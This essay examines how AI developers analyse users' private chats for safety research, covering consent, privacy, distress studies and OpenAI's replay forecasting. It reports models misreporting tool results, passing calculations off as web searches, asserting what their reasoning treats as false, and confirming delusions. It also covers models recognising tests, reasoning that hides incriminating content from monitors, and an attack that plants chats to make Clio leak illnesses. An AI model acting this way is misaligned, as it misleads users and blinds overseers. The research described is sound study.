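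The false alarms also reduce privacy, because Anthropic's terms let it train on flagged chats even when the user has opted out. Someone whose résumé is wrongly flagged therefore has less control over it. Using Clio to fix such errors could give users more privacy than they would have without it.

The two uses overlap somewhat. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, when a research study finds violations, the company passes the aggregate results to its Safeguards team. Those results don't identify anyone, but the team can learn from them what to look for, and Anthropic has a version of Clio that can trace such activity to accounts. Anthropic does not automatically ban people based on clusters alone.

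### An attack and an outside audit

The 2024 tests looked for accidental leaks. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether someone could cause one deliberately. They built a local copy of Clio and gave it a mix of invented medical chats and real chats from WildChat. Their hypothetical attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and adds chats to the data to make the published descriptions reveal that person's illness. The attack worked on up to 65% of the target chats, and the illness it extracted was almost always correct. The model meant to catch leaks missed major ones. The attack worked less often on larger datasets, and the researchers did not try it on Anthropic's live system.

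Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how practical the attack was, and described some defences it was exploring. In August 2026 it reported on a pilot that let three outside groups design studies with Clio without seeing raw conversations. The groups were METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and teams at Stanford and Oxford. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential work to Claude in over half of conversations, although earlier research had suggested that they mostly kept such work for themselves.

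Anthropic also gave the descriptions from the pilot to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified nobody, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. This was a better test than the one in 2024 because the testers did not work for Anthropic. Company staff had reviewed every description by hand before releasing it.

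But the audit assumed an attacker who works only from published results. Anthropic had considered an attacker who plants chats, but dismissed the attack as impractical because the attacker wouldn't know when sampling would happen and the planted chats would have to be randomly selected from an enormous volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that an audit is most useful when it assumes a stronger attacker than seems likely today.

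Anthropic is probably right that the attack would be difficult in practice. The result is still important because the argument that Clio protects privacy depends on one layer catching what another misses, and the same attack got past all of them. Tamkin and colleagues had themselves listed correlated failures across stages as a remaining risk.

### What a formal guarantee costs

A size threshold can fail to protect someone's privacy even when it is applied correctly. Suppose a developer reports how many people in a group asked a chatbot about bankruptcy. Maria is in the group, and her neighbour knows what everyone else in it asked. If the count is 100 without Maria and 101 with her, both numbers pass a minimum of 50, and the neighbour can tell from the exact figure whether she asked.

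Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise before publication. If the noise typically shifts the count by about two, a published figure of 101 could easily have come from either 100 or 101. Formally, let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one conversation, and let M be the procedure that produces the published result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

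Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

A smaller ε limits how much one conversation can change the result, while δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose δ is zero and the neighbour initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Maria asked. With ε = 0.5, seeing the published figure can raise that to at most 62%. With ε = 5, the limit is over 99%, so the guarantee is hard to judge without knowing ε. The limit holds whatever the neighbour already knows, even if they plant extra chats.

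Google researchers have built a system of this kind, *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It adds noise when choosing cluster centres, estimating cluster sizes and counting keywords. The total ε is the sum of the values for these three steps. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. The model that writes the final description receives only the cluster's most common keywords, never the conversations. The privacy guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a model following an instruction to leave out names.

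Urania's privacy protections make its results less detailed. Noise of about two hardly matters in a cluster of a thousand conversations, but it makes a count of three meaningless, and Urania skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. Some versions use a list of only about 200 keywords, which may include none that suits an unexpected kind of misuse, even though finding the unexpected was one of the main reasons for building Clio. Urania can draw new keywords from private chats, but its privacy method favours words that many conversations share.

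Private analysis can also hide relationships between attributes. *SHIP* (2026), which describes Urania as a differentially private version of Clio, notes that most earlier work on discovering categories privately handles each attribute separately. A researcher using such a method might learn how many chats were in Japanese and how many concerned elder care, but not that elder care came up unusually often in Japanese conversations, as Tamkin and colleagues found with Clio.

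The loss of quality may be smaller than this suggests. Google used Urania to study requests to its image generator in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), which reports that evaluators in earlier tests preferred Urania's summaries to non-private ones. But someone comparing two summaries of the same topic would not notice other topics that the private system left out. Liu and colleagues also had to compare Urania with their own simplified version of Clio, because Anthropic had not published its implementation.

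The guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each person, so if someone discusses an illness in 20 separate chats, the effective ε can be up to 20 times larger. It also covers only the published summaries. Google still holds the conversations, and its software still processes them.

### Whether users can refuse

Anthropic's pages describe no way for an ordinary user to keep their conversations out of Clio research. According to ConductAtlas's comparison, the July 2026 privacy policy added research on societal impacts but offers an opt-out only for training and improving models. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings* describes the model improvement setting as a control over future training, and the help page on Clio doesn't mention an opt-out. Turning the setting off therefore probably doesn't affect whether Clio processes a person's chats.

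The 2026 pilot supports this reading, though it also shows that Anthropic can choose whom to sample based on what users have agreed to. For METR's study of Claude Code, a programming tool, the company sampled only consumer users who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. Anthropic mentions no such restriction for the Stanford and Oxford studies, which each used about 250,000 ordinary Claude conversations. It excluded business customers from all three studies.

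European users may also have a right to object to research on their conversations. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* said people might have this right when the company relies on its "legitimate interests", which included research. But a user has to know about the right and write to the company, which can refuse if it shows compelling grounds.

Asking people would not be difficult. When Anthropic changed its training terms in 2025, it showed existing users the choice in a pop-up window, according to *Updates to our consumer terms*. Anthropic also tells participants in its interview studies that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. These participants at least know which study they are being asked to join.

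### Does aggregation make consent unnecessary?

Tamkin and colleagues defend Clio mainly by pointing to its benefits. They argue that testing before release can't anticipate everything people will do with a model, and that the public needs to know how people use AI. Grouping and summarising text is also nothing new, and they think applying these methods to conversations with an AI is justified, given the privacy protections and the benefit to society.

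The general argument for not asking users is that consent protects people from having others learn things about them, so if the results reveal nothing about anyone in particular, there is nothing to consent to. Requiring consent could also bias the findings. A US ethics board might well accept this argument, since researchers who see only group descriptions are probably not using identifiable private information.

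One reply is that people can reasonably care what others do with their words, even when nobody can trace the words back to them. A person might be happy to help make Claude safer but not want to help Anthropic improve its product, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can serve both purposes. The Facebook researchers' point that software had counted the words doesn't answer this objection either. Clio is easier to defend than their study, though, because it doesn't change what users see.

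Group privacy is a harder problem. Suppose a study found that speakers of a minority language often asked how to avoid immigration checks. The finding would expose no individual, but a government could use it against the whole community, including people who had never used Claude. Tamkin and colleagues recognise this kind of risk and respond with regular audits. But their auditor checks for details that identify people or small groups, so it would give this finding a perfect score. Anthropic's 2026 threat model does not count broad patterns among anonymous users as a privacy harm, and leaves group privacy to "study design and approval". This is sensible, because individual consent wouldn't help community members who are not users, but it makes group privacy depend heavily on who approves the study.

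Anthropic currently oversees these studies itself. Its legal and privacy teams reviewed the pilot studies, and its Societal Impacts team made the final decision about what data to share. Civil society groups commented on Clio during its development, and Anthropic made some changes in response. The Imperial researchers saw the results only after Clio had processed the conversations. Neither the civil society groups nor the Imperial researchers had the power to stop a study.

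Tamkin and colleagues also accept that some users may find Clio invasive and lose trust in AI assistants. They promise to be "radically transparent", and they have published far more about their method than most companies would. But few users will read a long technical paper, and Anthropic can change the safeguards described in it. The 2024 paper listed Clio's lack of support for geographic analysis as a protection against misuse. By October 2026, Anthropic was using the renamed system to report what share of US conversations concerned politics. National figures are unlikely to harm anyone, but users had no say in the change.

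Aggregation weakens the case for requiring Anthropic to get everyone's permission in advance, at least for research that can't be traced to individuals. It is a much weaker reason to give people no way to refuse. An opt-out would make the samples somewhat less representative, but Anthropic accepted a bigger restriction for METR's study, which used only people who had opted in. Enforcement would need an exception, since spammers would otherwise opt out.

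## Studies of distress and dependence among chatbot users

OpenAI and Anthropic have used automated analysis to look for loneliness, delusions and suicidal thoughts in their users' conversations. This is more sensitive than counting requests for help with code, because the software has to classify a person's state of mind, which they may not have discussed with anyone else. Most of these users had not specifically agreed to the analysis. The exception was a group of volunteers in a trial that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

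### Logs and volunteers

OpenAI's first study of users' emotional well-being followed the 2024 announcement of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Some early testers told it "I'll miss you", according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT then studied users' emotional well-being in two ways at once, both described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025).

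OpenAI's researchers analysed the logs with 25 classifiers they had written, each a question for a language model to answer about a conversation, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support or whether the chatbot calls the user "honey". The software made about 36 million judgements on over 3 million conversations, and no person read the text. The researchers classed anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any day as a "power user" from then on. They linked the results to each person's internal account identifier so they could follow about 6,000 mostly English-speaking power users over three months. They also showed a pop-up survey to power users and a random control group, and received 4,076 responses.

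Most of the 6,000 users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Among about 400 who had also answered the survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more signs of loneliness and dependence. This is some evidence that the classifiers detected real differences between users.

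Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report the trial in more detail. They enrolled 2,539 adults, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or whatever the person liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

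On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month, but they also socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The differences were small. One standard deviation more daily use was associated with a dependence score 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale. The researchers adjusted for participants' earlier scores but did not assign how long anyone used ChatGPT, so something else in a person's life could have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness.

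The study randomly assigned participants to voice or text. Once the researchers controlled for time spent, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, though this advantage shrank or disappeared with heavy use. But the engaging voice led people to talk longer, 6.16 minutes a day compared with 4.35 for text. Because the voice itself affected time spent, controlling for time spent loses part of the benefit of randomising, so this result is weaker than it appears.

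| | Log analysis | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 6,000 heavy users followed, plus a control group | 981 volunteers who finished |
| What they agreed to | ChatGPT's general terms; the survey was optional | Analysis of their own chats and answers, for $100 |
| Who got the text | Software only | OpenAI, then MIT after OpenAI had removed personal details |
| Ethics approval | None reported; the researchers cite OpenAI's data policy | WCG IRB, a review board outside both institutions |
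| Main strength | Finds rare, very heavy users in ordinary life | Tests whether changing the chatbot changes people |
| Main weakness | Can't separate the chatbot's effect from, say, a divorce | Few heavy users; the average was 5.3 minutes a day |

The findings on voice show most clearly why it helps to have both chat logs and a randomized trial. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 chats, most classifiers found emotional cues 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when Phang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text, the text users showed at least as many cues. They concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. With only the logs, they might have concluded that talking aloud makes people emotional. The trial provided little evidence about extreme use, however, because even its most active participant averaged under 28 minutes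 a day.

Phang and colleagues wrote that users should be told about any experiment on emotional well-being and should have to opt in, a standard Facebook's researchers had not met in 2012. But OpenAI applied it only to experiments, so the heavy users in the logs did not opt in to having software score their chats for loneliness and dependence. The researchers describe no way to decline. OpenAI could easily have asked these users, since it was already showing them a pop-up survey. Asking would have biased the sample, but the survey already had that problem.

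The volunteers also received more care. Fang and colleagues gave them mental-health resources in the consent form and at the end of every survey, and watched for extreme use. Phang and colleagues report no similar measures for the heavy users in the logs, although they had the most reason to worry about these users.

### How many users are in crisis?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave estimates for the company's whole user base. It also reported how much an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that broke the company's guidelines.

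| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Bad replies in live traffic | Bad replies to hard cases, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | down 65% | down 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | down 65% | down 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | down about 80% | down 42% |

The live-traffic figures measure the update's improvement over the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared the update with the older GPT-4o.

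ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so these small percentages represent many people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put the numbers at 560,000 users with possible signs of psychosis or mania and around 1.2 million talking about suicide. The groups overlap, so adding the two figures would count some people twice.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation and how the model should respond. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions, and an automated system flagged conversations in live traffic. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially, because errors matter more when the thing being measured is rare. Suppose that 500 people in every million show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds 400 of them but also wrongly flags one in 2,000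 of everyone else, or about 500 people. The resulting estimate of 900 is nearly double the true number, and more than half of the people flagged show no such signs, even though the detector classifies about 99.9% of users correctly. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to tolerate some false positives but did not say how many.

The same guides shaped the update, which OpenAI released on 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal replies and rating the model's answers. On OpenAI's hardest test conversations about psychosis and similar problems, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the company had also announced that it would route sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer. The software that detects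 distress therefore affects which model a distressed person talks to, as well as producing statistics.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Futurism, citing *Wired*, pointed out that OpenAI was relying on its own benchmarks. The complaint is fair because the same guides defined both what the model should learn and what counted as success. A higher score shows that the model follows OpenAI's guides more closely, but not that distressed users were better off. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence because they came from people outside the company. But OpenAI recruited the clinicians, and they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

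Other researchers couldn't have repeated the count either. A Stanford team studying the same harms analysed the chat logs of 19 people. OpenAI's post also doesn't mention users' consent, an ethics review, or whether anyone read the flagged chats.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how the chatbot affects the user's judgement. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the research group ACS, define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. In a severe case of potential "reality distortion", for example, Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information.

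Researchers ran Clio on 1,499,397 Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model discarded over 92% as irrelevant, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion. In about 1 in 300, or roughly 5,000 conversations, the user seemed severely vulnerable, meaning in acute crisis or possibly in danger.

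In one group summary, Claude told people who believed they were being stalked by a conspiracy that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In another, people immediately regretted sending romantic messages that Claude had drafted. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

The researchers also analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users rated the riskier conversations more favourably than average. They gave less favourable ratings when they had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, but still rated conversations above average when they had adopted a false belief. Ratings therefore seem least useful as a warning when users have been misled and don't know it. Training directly on such ratings could make the problem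 worse. But the researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are rough. The larger model's rating exactly matched a human's 74% of the time and was within one level on a four-level scale 96% of the time, but an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. The 0.076% behind "1 in 1,300" is also not comparable with OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis, because OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, whereas Anthropic counted conversations in which the chatbot had said something seriously misleading.

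### Permission, and the limit of one transcript

The paper states on its first page that "No user data was viewed without permission." The statement doesn't specify who gave permission or what they were told. An appendix states that software processed the main sample without human review, and cites Anthropic's privacy policies and the Clio method rather than an ethics board.

A human labeller did read 50 conversations from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to check the ratings. The researchers deliberately included more conversations that looked severe, so the labeller was especially likely to read the words of people in a bad state. Anthropic may treat sending feedback as permission for this, but someone who clicked thumbs-down on an unhelpful answer may be surprised that a researcher then graded how vulnerable they were.

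The published summaries also contain short phrases in quotation marks, which the researchers describe as illustrative, not verbatim. One includes an unusual invented name, apparently for a user, the sort of detail Clio's instructions are meant to remove.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that privacy rules confined them to single transcripts, so they could not tell whether two conversations came from the same person. This seriously limits research on dependence, because someone who opens a new chat every hour to ask what to do next would look like many unrelated people with one small question each. The researchers also found that moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations during 2025. They could not say whether users had become more troubled or more willing to confide, or whether different people had started leaving ratings. Following the same users over time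 would have helped to separate these explanations.

OpenAI could track individual users over time because it linked three months of results to their accounts. Anthropic protected its users better but learned less about how they changed. It isn't obvious which company made the better choice, but a developer that wants to study individuals over time has a stronger reason to ask for their consent first, because it is building a record of each person's emotional life.

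### Inferring a state of mind without asking

The main argument for doing this research without individual consent is that developers have a duty to prevent harm. The chatbot may be contributing to the harm, and it is hard to defend a company that could find out but chooses not to. Studying volunteers can't fully replace studying conversation logs. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% is right, a trial of 981 typical users would include, on average, fewer than one person with signs of psychosis in a given week. People in crisis may also be less likely to enrol or to finish.

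Telling people individually could even harm them. Some users in Anthropic's sample believed that intelligence agencies were watching them, and a message saying that a company had assessed their mental state would have been unlikely to help. This is a good reason against notifying people when software flags them, but not against telling all users in advance that such analysis takes place.

The same vulnerability is also an argument for stricter consent. Someone writing to a chatbot during a breakdown is in no position to consider a privacy policy, and may reveal things they would otherwise keep to themselves. The Belmont Report's concern for people who can't decide for themselves arguably applies to them. In Europe, an inference about someone's mental health may also fall under the special legal protection for health data.

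The inference can also be wrong. Anthropic's software rated one group of users as moderately vulnerable, but they were writing fictional role-play about trauma, and very few had mentioned any distress of their own. A classifier meant to find users who treated Claude as their master also flagged users who made Claude call *them* master. Such errors do little damage in an anonymous count but matter much more if the label stays with someone's account.

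Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their own chats. The users reacted with more curiosity than distress, although most found at least one inference uncomfortable, usually because it misrepresented them or because they didn't expect the system to use it. They were fairly relaxed about the chatbot's developer having such inferences, but much less so about advertisers having them. This suggests that many users might accept safety research. But the participants had volunteered to have their histories analysed and could see the results, and the study was not about mental illness, so someone whom software had labelled delusional might react very differently.

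A rule that only vulnerable people must give special consent would defeat itself, because the developer would first have to work out who is vulnerable. The practical alternative is to ask everyone, preferably before they are in trouble, through a separate setting for research on mental health. Some of the people at greatest risk would refuse, which would make estimates like OpenAI's less accurate. But a developer can fix a failure without knowing exactly how common it is. It mainly needs enough examples, which a company with hundreds of millions of users would probably still have.

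The duty to prevent harm strongly supports detecting distress during a conversation so that the chatbot can respond well, and it gives reasonable support to anonymous counts. It is a weaker justification for keeping months of emotional labels linked to people's accounts without asking them, even if the research is useful.

### Does finding someone at risk create a duty to help?

If a researcher learned from a questionnaire that a participant was planning suicide, most people would expect the researcher to act. Chatbot developers now find signs of suicidal planning on a scale no research team has faced before.

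Sharma and colleagues could not have contacted the people behind their roughly 5,000 worrying conversations, because the research version of Clio can't trace anyone. It seems reasonable to say that they therefore had no duty to contact them. But Anthropic chose that design, and a critic could fairly ask why the enforcement version can trace a spammer when the research version can't trace someone who is suicidal. The best answer is probably that tracing would frighten many people away from the chatbot.

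Anthropic's data include one group of users in acute suicidal crisis who refused to contact any helpline or any other person, and kept Claude as their only contact. Some of them might have told nobody at all if they had thought that confiding in Claude would bring the police to their door. False alarms are another problem. If OpenAI sent someone to check on everyone it flags for suicidal planning, it would make over a million visits a week, an unknown share of them to people in no danger. Staff would have to read a huge number of private conversations to tell who was in danger.

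These objections apply much more to outside intervention than to help within the conversation. A chatbot can suggest a helpline, stop agreeing with a delusion or encourage the user to call a friend without anyone at the company learning who that user is. The developer's duty to provide this help doesn't depend on a researcher having found a particular person who needs it, because the developer already knows that such people are talking to its product.

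Helping users in distress can require keeping more data about them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes research on making the model respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then starts another. This requires the system to carry some information about the person's state of mind from the first chat to the second. A user might welcome that record during a crisis but be uneasy about it a year later, so the developer should decide in advance how long to keep it and let the user see and delete it.

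## OpenAI's replay of private conversations to test unreleased models

While the studies of distress examined the effects of released chatbots on people, OpenAI also uses stored conversations to predict how a model will behave before release. The company calls its replay method Deployment Simulation and published it in full in June 2026. The results are the best measurements so far of what private chats add to safety testing.

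### How a replay works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps.

1. **Sampling.** Software picks a user's message at random from recent chats with the current model. It keeps the conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it, including the old model's reply.
2. **Replay.** The unreleased model writes its own reply, which the user never sees.
3. **Audit.** Another model searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
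4. **Forecast.** A grading model checks each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour, following fixed instructions. The share of bad replies becomes the forecast.
5. **Check.** After the release, the same grader marks the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Software first removed account identifiers and identifying details. The study excluded conversations from business customers and OpenAI staff, chats with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which do not appear in a user's history. About 700,000 of the conversations came from the weeks just after the release of GPT-5.4, and the researchers used these to check their forecasts.

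### How good were the forecasts?

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty. The table shows five of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misreporting the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
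| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best in the first row, where GPT-5.4 misreported its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2 had and the forecast was almost exactly right. In the last three rows, the forecast was well below the old model's rate, but the actual rate was above it. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 models in the study. If something happens 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7.

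The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, OpenAI's name for passing off calculations as web searches. It was about 21 times as common as predicted. Yet detecting it was also the method's main success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during the period. When they later replayed older chats with GPT-5.1, the automated audit found it. But they already knew about it, and it was fairly common. They accept that this one result is limited evidence about what else the audit would catch.

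The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when people were already using the model. Nobody on the team looked at the actual rates until the next day, so the new forecasts were still blind, but they came too late to inform the release decision. After seeing the results, the researchers corrected two errors that had made their method look better than it was.

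OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had answered them badly. The researchers compared the two methods on forbidden content, using the 13 cases across three releases in which a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the prompts' six failures concerned extremist content, where no model had answered any of them badly, so the prompts offered no prediction. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with replays correct in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

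For GPT-5.4, replays were no more accurate overall than simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, even though replays take much more work. Many of the rates had hardly changed, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat. But among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replays were more accurate than that forecast for eight. Behaviours that change this much matter more for safety, and a developer can't know in advance which ones they will be.

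Most of the large errors came from differences between the test set-up and the real ChatGPT, not from changes in what people asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect set-up, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, since engineers can fix a set-up more easily than they can predict what users will do.

A problem that is harder to fix is that the same grader produces both the forecast and the result it is checked against. If the grader missed half of a model's lies in the replays, it would probably miss half of them after release too, and the forecast would still look accurate. The grader also relies partly on the model's written reasoning to detect dishonesty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. If this trend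 continues, replays could show falling rates of dishonesty even if the models are no more honest.

By July 2026 OpenAI was using the method for new releases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 chats with its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It decided that the rise did not materially change the model's risk. OpenAI also gave a median simulation error of 1.2 times, but it measured this by replaying GPT-5.5's chats with GPT-5.5 itself, which is easier than predicting a new model. The company had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5. This weakens oversight, because people can hold a developer to account for a forecast only if somebody can check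 it later.

The published evidence shows that replays improve prediction, but much less of it covers how often they have prevented harm. OpenAI says the method has informed its safety fixes and release decisions, but gives no example of a release it delayed or changed as a result.

### Can the model tell that it is a replay?

A second advantage of real chats is that they don't look like tests. OpenAI has noted that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real chats and a far higher share of traditional tests. Most of the real chats it mislabelled came from people trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

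Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor it. They found such thoughts in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replays, but in 62% of tests designed to provoke scheming. Tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last looked at it, also happen in real use, but according to one reply under a forum post by Williams and colleagues, they still make a model suspect a test.

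The similar percentages show that replays avoid the obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, that make traditional tests recognizable. They don't quite prove that GPT-5.2 could not tell a replay from a real chat, since it never had to choose between them.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Developers want a great many chats because some of the worst failures are rare. If a failure occurs in a share p of chats, the chance that any one chat is free of it is 1 − p. The chance that n independent chats are all free of it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

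P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a medicine in one chat out of 100,000. A developer that examines 100,000 chats has a 63% chance of finding a case. To reach 95%, it needs about 300,000 chats, or 3/p, where p is the failure rate. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same rule to state that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing a failure that occurs at a rate of about 0.003%.

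The smallest failure rate that a developer can expect to detect in n chats is therefore about 3/n. This is one in 434,000 with 1.3 million chats, and one in 43,000 with a tenth as many.

Seeing a failure once may not be enough to recognise it as a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. By this stricter standard, the 700,000 chats with GPT-5.4 were enough to detect any new kind more common than 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000. The last column of the table shows the equivalent thresholds for the other sample sizes.

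| Chats | 95% chance of at least one case | Reliable detection by the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 1 in 434,000 | 1 in 65,000 |
| 700,000 | 1 in 234,000 | 1 in 35,000 |
| 130,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 6,500 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the grader detects every case it reads. If it detects only half, the developer needs twice as many chats. The 1.3 million chats were also spread over four models. The GPT-5.4 forecast relied on chats with GPT-5.2, and the study had about 200,000 of those.

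If OpenAI had asked for permission and got only 130,000 chats, 15 of the 20 tracked misbehaviours would still appear about 15 times or more, at the rates measured for GPT-5.4. The other five would be hard to measure, and they include some of the misbehaviours that are easiest to justify studying, such as unsafe replies about self-harm (3.7 per 100,000) and replies that reinforce delusions or mania (5.2 per 100,000).

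But a lack of willing users is unlikely to limit the sample. If one in a hundred of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users agreed, and each had a single conversation a week, OpenAI would have 8 million chats every week. The bigger concern would be whether those users were typical. Replays of WildChat, whose users had opted in, had an average error of 2.44 times, compared with 1.75 times for OpenAI's own data, but WildChat was also two to three years out of date.

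Neither opt-in nor opt-out consent helps much in detecting the rarest failures. A failure that occurs in one in ten million conversations has only a 12% chance of appearing even in a sample of 1.3 million. Yet if 800 million people each had one conversation a week, it would affect about 80 of them every week.

### Finding failures in users' moods

A replay stops at the new model's reply, so it lacks the user's next message, which is often the best evidence that something went wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an earlier OpenAI method that uses this evidence. AI judges search past conversations for ones in which the user's mood gets worse, try to work out whether ChatGPT caused it, and group the failures into themes. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to include a violation of the Model Spec,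 OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

Sheahan gives seven examples from individual chats. In one, a person who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT described a different earthquake, and when the person objected, it insisted there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. In another, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The user ran it and reported that all their data was gone. A third user waited for hours while ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do.

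The spreadsheet case shows most clearly what this method adds. The request was ambiguous and the code might have looked reasonable to a grader, so the mistake became apparent only when the user came back to complain, and a replay would not have included a complaint.

The method is much less suited to failures that users enjoy, like the false beliefs in the study by Sharma and colleagues. Someone whose chatbot flatters them or agrees with their delusion may become more cheerful, so a search for worsening moods would miss the conversation.

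The examples also raise a privacy question that aggregate statistics do not. Clio would have discarded each of these stories as a group of one. Sheahan paraphrased them, translated them into English and removed direct quotations, so a stranger is unlikely to recognise anyone, though the users might recognise themselves. In one chat, a person repeatedly asked how to make a girl they were interested in cry, and ChatGPT supplied increasingly harsh tactics. The person grew anxious and began to tie their worth to whether the girl would reply. OpenAI used only chats from people whose settings allowed it to use their data for improving its models. Even so, that person may not have expected to become an example in a blog post, and the girl had no setting to control whether the chat was used.

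Another example shows how research on a model can turn into scrutiny of the user. ChatGPT had polished a message begging someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. The AI judge flagged the chat because it took the pleas as signs that the user was in distress. Sheahan treats the case as possible misuse by the user, and notes that misuse can lead to action against an account. The post does not report any action against this user. Still, a user who agreed to help improve the model has probably not considered that their chats could lead to action against their account.

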